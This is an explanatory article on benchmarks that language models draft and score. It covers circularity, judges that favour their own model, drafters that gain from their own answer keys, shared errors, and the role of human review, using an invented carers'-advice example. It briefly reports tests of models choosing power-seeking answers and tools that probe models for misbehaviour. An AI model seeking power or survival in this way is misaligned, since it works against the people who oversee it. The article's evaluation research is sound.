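# AI-drafted benchmarks scored by AI judges: the risk of circularity and the role of human anchors

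## What it means for AI models to write and mark the same test

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring method that developers and researchers use to compare AI models. If a task has one right answer, such as a letter in a multiple-choice question, a simple program can mark it. To test advice or explanation, which have no single right answer, someone has to invent the situations, decide what a good answer contains and read what the models wrote. Developers now often give this work to language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Language models had generated some of the test items in 31.2% of these benchmarks and did at least part of the scoring in 17.1%.

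A benchmark of this sort has four roles. A drafting model writes the scenarios, which are situations, questions or conversations to put to the candidates, the models being tested. A drafting model, often the same one, also writes the criteria, each a single checkable statement about what an answer should or should not contain. The criteria for a scenario, with any weights, make up its rubric. A judge, also a language model, scores each candidate's answer against the rubric.

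In an invented example, a charity wants to know which of three models, A, B and C, gives the best advice to people who look after an ill or disabled relative at home. It has model A write 200 scenarios. In one, a woman explains that her father, who has dementia, gets up four or five times a night and that she has hurt her back lifting him, and asks how to keep him in bed. Model A then writes four criteria for the answer: it should suggest looking for a cause, such as pain; propose ways to make walking about at night safer; not recommend sedatives without a doctor's involvement; and acknowledge how tired she is. Model B answers. Model A, now the judge, marks three of the four criteria as met, so the answer scores 75 out of 100. The charity averages each model's 200 scores and publishes the averages as a leaderboard.

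Real benchmarks come close to this. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) scored 21 models on written questions from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities, using the same arithmetic of criteria met divided by criteria set. People wrote the questions, but Sabiá-4, a model from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, wrote the criteria, marked every answer and was one of the 21 models tested. The paper acknowledges this as "a potential circularity". A benchmark is circular when models that help write or mark it are also being tested, or are related to models that are. Models are related if they belong to the same family, meaning one developer's line, because such models tend to share training data and style.

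### Why developers accept the arrangement

The plainest reason to use AI models this way is cost. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) is a benchmark for AI that supports carers, built at the caregiving-AI company GiveCare. Madad puts the cost of a full run of ten models on 17 scenarios at $12 to $15, and contrasts this with a Google framework for health AI that relied on 18 general and 15 clinical raters. The $12 to $15 does not cover having people check whether the AI judge was right.

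Speed matters about as much. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), which is mostly a list of warnings, notes that human assessors need recruiting, training and time, while a model can label an answer almost at once. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, presents a tool in which models write scenarios, play the user and judge the result. The team used it to test 16 models for four kinds of misbehaviour. Conceiving, refining and generating the tests took a few days. With three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, there were 19,200 conversations in total, which no small team could have written or read by hand in that time.

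Models also make it easy to cover a field evenly. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) divides engineering by field, subfield, type of question and difficulty, and a language model wrote fifty questions with reference answers for every combination. Three judges marked seven candidates on a tenth of the dataset, more than 5,000 questions, and produced 115,962 scores.

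Benchmarks can also saturate quickly. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest observed score. They compared the gap between the first and fifth model on each of 60 benchmarks with the statistical uncertainty in that gap. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60, and 42.9% of the benchmarks less than two years old had already saturated. A team that needs a new test every year therefore has good reason to use a model that can draft one in an afternoon.

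This last argument is weaker than it looks. Akhtar and colleagues found that larger test sets saturated less, which favours cheap drafting, but when they compared benchmarks of similar age, those curated by experts also saturated less. Fully synthetic benchmarks had shown little saturation, but they were too new for that to be strong evidence.

### Three ways the carers' scores can go wrong

Suppose the charity also employs experienced advisers who could read every answer and score it properly. Their rubric for the night-waking scenario has a fifth criterion, missing from model A's, that the answer should ask whether the daughter can go on like this and tell her where she can get help for herself. The advisers consider this essential and would add something similar to every other scenario. The first column of figures below shows the scores they would give, and each of the other columns shows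 what the leaderboard might show instead. All the figures are invented.

| Candidate | Advisers' scores | Judge favours A | Judge too generous to all | Essential criterion missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 69 | 77 | 75 |
| B | 66 | 66 | 81 | 70 |
| C | 56 | 56 | 71 | 65 |

When the judge favours model A, A overtakes model B without having given better advice. The cause may lie in the marking or in the drafting. Researchers use the term self-preference when a judge rates its own answers higher than their quality warrants, and generator self-bias when a model does relatively better on items it wrote.

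When the judge is too generous to every model, the ranking is right but the scores are too high. Whether that matters depends on how people use the scores. A model must pass Madad's benchmark before deployment, which requires a score of at least 70% and no automatic failures. If the charity applied the same 70-point threshold, it would approve all three models using the judge's scores and none using its advisers' scores.

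In the last column, the judge applies the four criteria perfectly, so an audit against the rubric would find no fault. But the rubric has no criterion for asking about the daughter's own situation, which 50% of B's answers do, compared with 20% of C's and only 10% of A's. Without that criterion, B gets no credit for asking, all three scores rise, and A moves into first place.

The charity can detect the favouritism towards A without consulting its advisers. When model C marks the answers of A and B, A's three-point lead becomes a four-point deficit. The other two failures can survive that test. Algebra shows why a judge's generosity can go undetected. Each candidate's score can be written as q + b + d, where q is the score the advisers would give, b is an error shared by all candidates, and d is an error specific to that candidate. The gap between A and B is then (q_A − q_B) + (d_A − d_B).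 The shared error b cancels, so no ranking of the candidates can reveal it. A second judge would reveal it only if it were less generous than the first, and even then the charity wouldn't know which judge the advisers would agree with.

The missing criterion is even harder to find this way. If Model C marks with A's rubric, it will miss what A missed. If the charity has C write its own rubric, C may include the fifth criterion, but comparing the two rubrics cannot show whether that criterion is essential. A shared bias is an error common to most models, and comparing models with one another cannot reveal it.

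The engineering benchmark, which used three judges from three developers, illustrates the generous-judge problem. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 0.41 points below the overall mean and Mistral Small 3 marked 0.29 above it. These offsets were about the same for all seven candidates, so the ranking was the same whichever judge was used. This is decent evidence that no judge favoured particular candidates. It doesn't show which level of marking a practising engineer would endorse, and averaging the three judges' marks is no better for determining that than using any one judge's marks.

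Researchers have begun to measure how far models share their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate across models, and more strongly between models that are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. At that correlation, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, which matches the paper's own figure. This estimate uses the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n equally correlated opinions, where ρ is the correlation, which gives 10 / 2.89 here. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis had ignored the shared errors.

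### Circularity is a risk, which is less than a verdict

A circular score can still be correct. Sabiá-4 wrote the criteria for the Brazilian exam benchmark and marked the answers, yet it scored 8.60 out of 10, outside the top five and half a point behind the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This did not put it in first place, but the result does not show that it deserved its 8.60 either. Using the same model for both tasks removes a reason for trusting the score, so someone has to check it.

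Dietz and colleagues tested this kind of circularity on search systems. They took entries from a 2024 retrieval competition and had Umbrela, an evaluator based on a language model, re-sort each system's results. They then scored the re-sorted results with both Umbrela's own relevance labels and human ones. On a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, twelve systems scored above 0.95 by Umbrela's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human labels. Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original entries. It took the human labels to show both that the re-sorting had improved the results and that Umbrela's scores greatly overstated their quality.

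### Where people can enter

A human anchor is a point where evidence or judgement from people, formed independently of the models, determines part of the benchmark. The carers' benchmark could have human anchors in four places.

Before model A drafts anything, the charity can collect human source material, such as real questions from its helpline and the professional standards its advisers follow, and have A derive the scenarios and criteria from it. Santos and colleagues did this for their criteria, which Sabiá-4 derived from the two universities' official expected answers.

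Once drafts exist, advisers can read them and delete, correct or add criteria. This review by practitioners is the most direct remedy for the missing fifth criterion. *RubRIX* (2026) presents a rubric for the risks in AI answers to family carers, and reports that two clinicians examined its risk categories and that their comments led to changes. For marking legal exams, *SoK* (2026) treats expert review of any model-drafted rubric as compulsory, because a poor rubric can cause the same error on every script and so make every grade "consistent and wrong".

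People can also decide which models may judge, how much each criterion weighs, and what counts as a pass. Madad, for instance, tied one automatic failure to an Illinois statute that restricts medical advice from AI systems.

Finally, people can score a sample of the answers, and the charity can use this calibration sample to estimate and correct the judge's errors. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 conversations by hand and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between their scores and their best judge's. Rank correlation can't detect a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount, so it helps that they also compared the scores in low, middle and high bands. Agreement was best in the low and high bands.

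A human anchor supports only the part of the benchmark that people have checked. Two human reviewers checked Sabiá-4's marking on 200 criterion-level decisions. The first agreed with it on 89.5% and the second on 87%, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%. Sabiá-4's typical mistake was to give credit that the reviewers withheld. This is useful evidence about how generously it marks, but the reviewers applied criteria that Sabiá-4 had written, so their check could not have revealed a missing criterion. The reviewers' independence also matters. Dietz and colleagues warn of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people who see a model's labels trust them, so an adviser who skims A's rubric and approves it is a very weak anchor.

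### What two reviews found

Many published benchmarks offer little evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found some evidence in 53.4% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed. That count is generous, since it includes cases where the developers merely argued that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The review covers academic conferences up to 2024, so it may not describe what companies now publish.

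Safety benchmarks are no better. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They coded them by hand and advise readers to treat the counts as indicative. About 81% of the benchmarks tested only for risks that the developers had defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, which do not show how serious a failure is. Only 38% explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Yu and colleagues call the result a "proxy-of-a-proxy", because a scenario stands in for the real harm and a number stands in for what happened in the scenario. They add that the "true value" behind that number typically comes from an automated labeller or a language-model judge.

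## How AI-drafted scenarios can favour the model that wrote them

In 2022, Anthropic released an early large set of model-written evaluations, which are test questions written by a language model. Its Advanced AI Risk dataset has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 traits, such as a desire for power or for survival. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and a language model wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked. The model-written questions were quick to produce and could cover situations that nobody on the team had thought of.

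Many of the questions were faulty. A few answer options contained hints, in one case the words "PICK THIS". Some entries had options but no question, others appeared more than ten times, and the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were inverted. The human-written and model-written questions also produced different results for the same model. Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. An inverted key in one of the two sets could alone produce such a gap, but the average difference across all 16 traits was still 23 percentage points. The human-written questions were not a gold standard either. GPT-4o mini gave them an average quality score of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones.

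Faults like these can spoil a test for every candidate. This dataset can't show whether the drafting model also gains from having written the test, because questions about traits have no right answers that could raise its score. Two candidates are also too few to show whether the shared model family explains why the results of Haiku, a relative of the early Claude model that wrote the questions, differed more between the two sets than those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (23 points against 14). To measure generator self-bias, researchers need several models to write one test each, and every model to take all the tests.

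### A model's advantage on its own test

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, ran this experiment with seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model wrote a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, with answer keys, and all seven then took every test. For comparison, the models also took two established tests made by people, MATH and MMLU-Pro.

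Raw scores would mislead here, because one model may write easier questions than another. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide a model's score by the mean score of a group of reference models on the same test. A model's self-bias is that ratio on its own test minus the same ratio on the human-made test:

self-bias = (own-test score ÷ reference mean on own test) − (human-test score ÷ reference mean on human test)

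Suppose model A scores 0.80 on the test it wrote and the reference models average 0.64, a ratio of 1.25. On the human-made test, A scores 0.69 and the reference models average 0.60, a ratio of 1.15. A's self-bias is the difference between the two ratios, 0.10. If A had kept its 15% lead from the human-made test, it would have scored 0.736 on its own test, so writing the test raised its score by about six points.

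The measured bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. In the carers' example, where the advisers' scores average about 61, a bias of 0.103 would add about six points to A's score, more than B's four-point lead. It is doubtful that a figure from mathematics applies to advice for carers, for reasons that become clear when the bias is split into its parts.

The human-made baseline was also flawed, because some of the models had apparently seen questions from MATH or MMLU-Pro in training. A statistical test for contamination flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. These models did unusually well on the human-made test, which makes their self-bias look smaller than it is and the other models' look larger. The averages are more reliable than the figures for single models because the seven models also served as the reference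 group, so their ratios on any one test must average exactly 1, however contaminated the test. Contamination therefore shifts measured bias from one model to another without changing the average. The average of 0.103 means that a model typically scored about 10% above the group's mean on the mathematics test it had written.

The ratio can also hide a bias when a test is very easy. If the reference models averaged 0.90 on A's test, a perfect score would give A a ratio of only 1.11. Subtracting A's ratio of 1.15 on the human-made test gives a self-bias of −0.04, as if A had put itself at a disadvantage.

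### Why the answer key matters most

Yuan and colleagues looked for the source of the advantage by changing one part of a test at a time. They tested the effect of wording by having each model paraphrase the human-made questions while keeping the human answer key. They tested the effect of the answer key by keeping the human-made questions and having each model write the answers. They tested the effect of question choice by using the model's own questions but having a different model, OpenAI's o3-mini, paraphrase and answer them.

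| What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Answer key only | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions only | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording only | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The parts overlap, so their sum is greater than the whole. The answer key accounts for 67% of that sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

The figures for the choice of questions are the least reliable. The definition requires people to paraphrase and answer the questions, but Yuan and colleagues found this impractical at the scale they needed and used o3-mini instead. Two of the seven models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, come from the same developer as o3-mini. If they share its mistakes, its answer key favoured them more than a human one would have. The answer-key row doesn't have this weakness, since both its questions and its baseline came from people.

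A model can benefit from errors in the answer key it wrote. Suppose A regularly mishandles questions about successive percentage discounts, and it writes one with its usual wrong answer in the key. When A takes the test, it repeats the mistake and gets the mark, while B answers correctly and loses the mark. This raises A's score and lowers the group's mean. It could have happened often in the mathematics tests, where o3-mini judged 87.7% of the answers in the keys correct on average, and so about one in eight wrong.

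Yuan and colleagues also prove a general version, which holds regardless of which answers are true. Let p_A(y) be the probability that model A gives answer y to a question. If A writes the key and later takes the test, the two answers match with probability Σ p_A(y)². If B wrote the key, A matches it with probability Σ p_A(y)p_B(y). Say A answers X 80% of the time and Y 20%, while B answers X 30% of the time and Y 70%. A then matches its own key 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and B's key only 38% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7). Averaged over a group of models, agreement with a model's own key is never lower than agreement with keys from the whole group. The difference is proportional to the sum of (p_A(y) − p_B(y))² over all pairs of models and all answers, so it is zero only if all the models give each answer with the same probability.

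Developers can avoid much of this by not relying on the drafting model's own knowledge for the answer key. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 material that the candidates did not see. For history, GPT-4 wrote questions from Wikipedia articles, and for mathematics, it wrote Python code with each question that produced the answer when run. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark on understanding body movement in video, limits the drafting model's role further. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafts the questions and is also a candidate, but it only fills in fixed question templates, and set rules generate both the right answer and the wrong options from annotations of the video. The developers also had Gemini and three other models try the questions without the video, and removed any that Gemini and at least one of the others got right, so this filter is unlikely to favour Gemini.

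An open-ended scenario has no answer key. The message about the father who gets up at night, for example, is only a question, so Model A can't put a wrong answer into it. If the split in the table held for such scenarios, only the choice of subject and the wording would still favour Model A, and neither contributed more than 0.025.

That would be good news for the charity, but multiple-choice questions leave less room for wording and subject to affect the result. A carer's message runs to several sentences, and its tone and detail may prompt the kind of reply that the drafting model tends to write. Source texts for translation have no answer key either, and *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) did find that texts a model had written favoured that model. The charity's benchmark also still needs criteria for a good answer. If A writes them, they can have the same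 effect as a biased answer key, because A will probably leave out of its own answers whatever it didn't think to include in the criteria.

### Mixing the drafters

Yuan and colleagues propose using several models as drafters to dilute the biases of each one. This remedy depends on the models having different biases, and it has four steps.

A model can favour itself by writing questions only about what it does well. Pooling ideas from all the drafting models should prevent this. Each model lists attributes that a question might have, such as its topic or the number of reasoning steps it needs, with possible values for each. Each model then sees the pooled lists, consolidates them and writes its questions from the result.

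A drafting model picked at random then rewords each question without changing its meaning, so no test keeps a single model's style.

All the drafting models then answer every question. The model that wrote the question reads their answers and reasoning, then chooses the answer key again. Yuan and colleagues call this label calibration. It raised the share of keys that o3-mini judged correct only from 87.7% to 89.2%, but it can still reduce bias, because the remaining errors are less likely to come from the model that wrote the question.

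The last step combines the tests into one and gives more weight to those with less bias. Normally there is no human-made test to measure the bias against, so the combined test serves as a substitute. All the tests start with equal weight. The algorithm scores each model on the weighted mix, correlates these scores with the models' scores on each test, and sets each test's new weight in proportion to its correlation, counting negative correlations as zero. It repeats this until the weights settle, then draws questions from each test in proportion to its weight.

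The table shows the results of each stage. "Agreement" is the correlation between models' scores on the drafted test and on the human-made one. The starting bias differs slightly from the earlier figures because this experiment drew its reference models from a pool of 16.

| Version of the test | Bias, mathematics | Agreement, mathematics | Bias, language | Agreement, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
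| One drafter | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| With pooled attributes, paraphrasing and calibration | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| The same, with drafters mixed equally | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| The same, with drafters weighted | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a commonsense-reasoning task and a simpler drafting method. Across all these settings, average agreement with the human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The full procedure uses about 30% more tokens, the units of text that developers pay for.

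In mathematics, mixing the drafters equally accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in bias. Weighting the mix adds little unless there are many drafters. With three drafters, the equal mix had a bias of 0.031 and the weighted mix 0.030; with seven, the figures were 0.008 and 0.005. A team with only three drafting models might as well draw equally from each.

The procedure does nothing about errors that the drafting models share, and in places it could entrench them. Label calibration shows the drafter the other models' answers, so a mistake that most of them make appears to the drafter as the majority answer. The weighting treats disagreement with the group as a sign of bias. This worked very well in the original experiments, where the weights correlated at 0.965 with how closely each test agreed with the human-made one, but those tasks had right answers that most of the models could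 often find. If four drafters write scenarios about lifting and medication, and a fifth writes about carers who have stopped sleeping, the fifth's scenarios may rank the candidates differently because they test something the others missed, and the algorithm would then give them the least weight.

Models seem to share some drafting habits. In preliminary trials, Li and colleagues found that their drafting model tended to propose well-known topics, which made the tests too easy. They had to show it how a candidate had scored on earlier topics before it looked for harder ones. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) prompted models to write new versions of two reading tests, one on negation and one on quantities. The new questions often met the original guidelines for validity, but they were easier for models than the human-written versions.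 Dividing by the reference mean is meant to remove this sort of difference, so self-bias can be near zero even when a test is too easy for every model. A charity worried about that would do better to draft its scenarios from its own helpline records than to add a sixth drafting model.

### Checking a benchmark with a second drafter

A cheaper precaution is to have two models draft the scenarios and check whether the results depend on which one wrote them. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a form of this in a field close to the carers' benchmark. They scored 49 models on emotional support across seven topics, with 30 scenarios per topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the scenarios on general distress, relationships, loneliness and major life changes. GPT-5.4 drafted those on grief, trauma and identity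 crises, using a prompt of the same form. Judge models then filtered out scenarios that steered the candidate towards particular advice, contained implausible details or repeated an earlier one.

Huang and colleagues wrote the nine scoring dimensions themselves, including whether a model holds back advice nobody asked for. The scores for the 49 models use seven of these. A later version added four dimensions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the main results do not depend on them. Writing the dimensions by hand removes one way the drafting model's preferences could affect the scores. They could still affect the scores through judging, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, which drafted four of the seven topics, also judged the conversations for the main results.

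Their cross-check found that each model family showed the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses in all seven topics, whichever model had drafted the scenarios. This is only weak evidence against a large drafting bias, because no topic had scenarios from both drafters. If Claude models had done worse on grief, nobody could have told whether the cause was the subject or GPT-5.4's way of writing about it. A real difference between topics could also have hidden a drafting bias by offsetting it. Having both models draft scenarios for all seven topics would have separated the effect of the topic from that of the drafter. Huang and colleagues name a set of scenarios from purely human sources as a natural next step.

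*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools and images, reports a better-controlled check of whether scenarios favour the model that wrote them. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the official scenarios. GPT-5.4 then wrote new ones using the same outlines and images, and the developers compared 100 scenarios from each model. The two rankings of the candidate models had a correlation of 0.80, and the same models came first and last in both. GPT-5.4 succeeded on only 31% of its own scenarios, a lower rate than on Gemini's.

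A model can score lower on its own scenarios simply because they are harder, even if the result looks like the opposite of favouritism. Unlike the official scenarios, GPT-5.4's were not checked for solvability or reviewed by humans, so some of the tasks may have been impossible for any candidate. Because the outlines were fixed, the comparison also isolates only the effect of the writing-up. If the outlines themselves suited Gemini, both sets would have inherited the advantage and the comparison would not detect it.

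The coding benchmark *UniCode* (2025) shows why the other candidates' scores matter. DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.6% of the problems it had written and 56.6% of those written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The gap arose mainly because DeepSeek's problems were easier. GPT-5 also scored 4.8 points higher on DeepSeek's set, and o4-mini scored 3.3 points higher on it than on its own. Across six models, the scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.984.

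Some published checks for this bias do not adjust for how strong each model family is to begin with. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), for example, subtracts the average accuracy of all other models from that of the drafter's own family. The result is −0.53 for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini and 2.00 for Claude, and the paper treats all three as close to zero. But a weak family could gain several points from its own test and still score zero, and a strong one could score 2.00 without any bias.

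*DevBench* (2026) tested whether models do better on coding tasks drafted by a model from the same developer. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each drafted 684 tasks, and a regression predicted whether a candidate model would pass a task, controlling for the candidate's general ability and for which family drafted the task. The extra success when candidate and drafter shared a developer was small and not statistically significant. *BenchBench* (2026) found that, on one of its question sets, most families did slightly better on their own questions, but Claude and Qwen3 did worse. The paper warns that a family which writes harder questions can appear biased against itself.

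These results are less at odds with the 0.103 in mathematics than they seem. Yuan and colleagues traced most of that figure to errors in the answer key, whereas developers of coding tasks can check expected results by running code. Their breakdown implies a much smaller effect when the key has been checked, and a comparison of a handful of models could easily miss it.

The two checks that most resemble open-ended scenarios also do not rule out a small drafting effect. *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which describes people torn between two social roles, found no advantage for GPT-4.1 on scenarios that GPT-4.1 had written. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) tested whether models gave more biased answers to open-ended questions written by models from their own family, and found no significant difference. In both cases, the developers were testing a benchmark they had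 built.

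## What AI-drafted criteria reward and what they leave out

Developers often give the drafting model little more than the scenario. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) includes a prompt of this kind, which tells the model to act as a physician writing a rubric for an AI health assistant. The prompt shows the model a user's conversation and asks for things a good answer should do and things it must avoid, each with positive or negative points according to importance. Because the model gets no expert answer or clinical guideline, it has to rely on what it learned in training about good answers to such questions. It uses the same knowledge when it answers them itself, so its criteria are likely to resemble the answer it would have given.

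*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes criteria based on the task, on answers that models have already produced, and on outside knowledge such as legal statutes. A drafter that works from existing model answers can easily turn a common habit into a requirement.

Suppose model A adds a criterion to the night-waking rubric that requires advice to be organized under clear headings. A uses headings in 95% of its answers and B in 60%. With five equally weighted criteria worth 20 points each, this one gives A an average of 19 points and B 12, a seven-point advantage for A even if the judge marks headings flawlessly. If all three models used headings equally often, the result would be a shared bias instead.

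### A gap without an AI judge

A study of Korean school essays shows how far criteria can favour models even when humans do the marking. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, reanalysed the scores that three undergraduates in Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays. Students had written six of the essays, and four models, including GPT-4o, had written the other 24. The undergraduates had helped to write the rubric, which had 16 criteria worth 100 points. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' 53.44.

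Two criteria, correct spelling and a register suited to the genre, account for 8.19 points of the gap. Every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling, and 70 of the 72 register ratings were also full marks. The students scored higher on creative content (by 3.06 points), natural Korean phrasing (1.18) and creative expression (0.75).

The readers agreed well on total scores but poorly on the three criteria where students led. A developer revising this rubric might well drop those three criteria as unreliable. That would widen the models' lead from 18.35 points to 23.34, even though the rubric would have fewer total points.

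The rubric may still be fair, since spelling is part of good writing and the models may have written better essays. The heavy weight on expression does not explain the gap either. Expression carries half the points, compared with 10 out of 45 in the national framework that the readers drew on. Cutting it to that share and scaling up content and organisation in proportion would still leave a gap of about 19 points, because the models' lead on organisation was relatively larger.

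The sample is small, and the readers were not neutral. They had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it. Their opinions of AI writing could have affected both the criteria and the marks. But because people did the scoring, an AI judge's self-preference cannot have contributed to this gap, and replacing an AI judge with people would not have removed it.

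### Human and AI-drafted criteria on the same answers

The essay study had no AI-drafted rubric to compare with the human one. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of rubric on 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets. Both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction, and a human label records which is better. The instructions cover general chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction-following and safety.

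Expert annotators wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, keeping only what both supported. The annotators drafted the criteria without seeing the answers, so they could not tailor the criteria to the answer they preferred.

Judge models then picked the better answer in each pair under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had drafted from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human label, where guessing would score 50%.

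| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between the rubrics, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |

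The gap is a difference in percentage points and averages 26 for these seven judges, though the paper describes it as 27%. (For GPT-OSS-120B, the paper's accuracy figures give a gap of 28.3, but it prints 27.3.) For five of the seven, drafting a rubric improved accuracy by less than five points over having no rubric.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs. They kept a pair only if the instruction made complex or unstated demands, if the worse answer looked better on the surface, or if the reasoning contained errors that might not show in the final answer. A worse answer could look better by being at least one and a half times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident. This helps explain why two judges without a rubric did worse than guessing. On ordinary pairs, a judge without a rubric would be right more often, so a human rubric could improve its accuracy less. The 27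 points therefore don't estimate how much accuracy judges lose with AI-drafted criteria on an average task.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the judge. Two people and Gemini marked the same 100 pairs, once with the human rubrics and once with rubrics that Gemini had drafted. The people were right on 92% of pairs with the human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's, while Gemini was right on 83% and 54%. Switching to Gemini's rubrics therefore lowered accuracy by about 30 points for both the people and Gemini, while replacing the people with Gemini lowered it by only seven to nine. With 100 pairs these figures are rough, but a difference of 30 points is much too large to be noise. The people could presumably recognize a good answer, but they still often chose the wrong one when they used Gemini's rubrics.

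Drafting more rubrics did not help either. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 of its own rubrics per instruction instead of four. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria taken at random from the human rubric, but only 58.0% with its own full rubric. Even with all the human criteria, no judge exceeded 85.3%, partly because judges sometimes misapply sound criteria.

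### An impossible request

One instruction is to write generic Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB's format and handles "all the cases". Nobody can realistically cover every case, so the human rubric requires the answer to acknowledge this, define which queries it will support, and provide code for only those queries.

The model-drafted rubric treats "all the cases" as a requirement. It also requires specific software libraries and a design pattern, none of which the user mentioned.

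The first answer is a partial converter that claims to handle everything. The second explains that full coverage isn't feasible and offers a limited version. The second answer wins under the human rubric because it is honest about its scope, but loses under the model's rubric because it is incomplete. The judge can apply each rubric correctly and still reach opposite verdicts.

Another user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it gives credit to an answer that assumes 3% and none to one that asks. In both examples, the drafter took the request at face value and listed what a complete response would contain. Models often answer requests this way too, and such criteria reward them for it.

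The same tendency lowers accuracy most on the safety pairs, where the right answer is often to refuse. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in only 25.3% of these pairs with its own rubric, compared with 91.3% with the human rubric. When one prompt requested explicit content about a real person, the model's criteria required the requested details, and none allowed for a refusal.

The carer's message carries a similar risk. She asks how to keep her father in bed, so a drafter taking her literally would require three ways of keeping him there. Model A's draft avoided this by requiring safer ways to walk about at night, but it was still based on the assumption that the daughter would go on providing the care. It left out the advisers' fifth criterion, which calls that assumption into question.

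### Measuring what a draft leaves out

Zhang and colleagues use two measures to compare an AI-drafted rubric with a human one. Criterion recall is the share of human criteria that at least one of the model's criteria matches. The hallucination rate is the share of the model's criteria that match no human criterion:

recall = human criteria matched ÷ all human criteria

hallucination rate = model criteria with no match ÷ all model criteria

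If model A has its original four criteria plus the one about headings, it covers four of the advisers' five criteria, so its recall is 80%. One of its own five matches none of the advisers', so its hallucination rate is 20%.

Real drafts did much worse. Zhang and colleagues tested five published methods of drafting rubrics.

| Method | Average number of criteria | Recall | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
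| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

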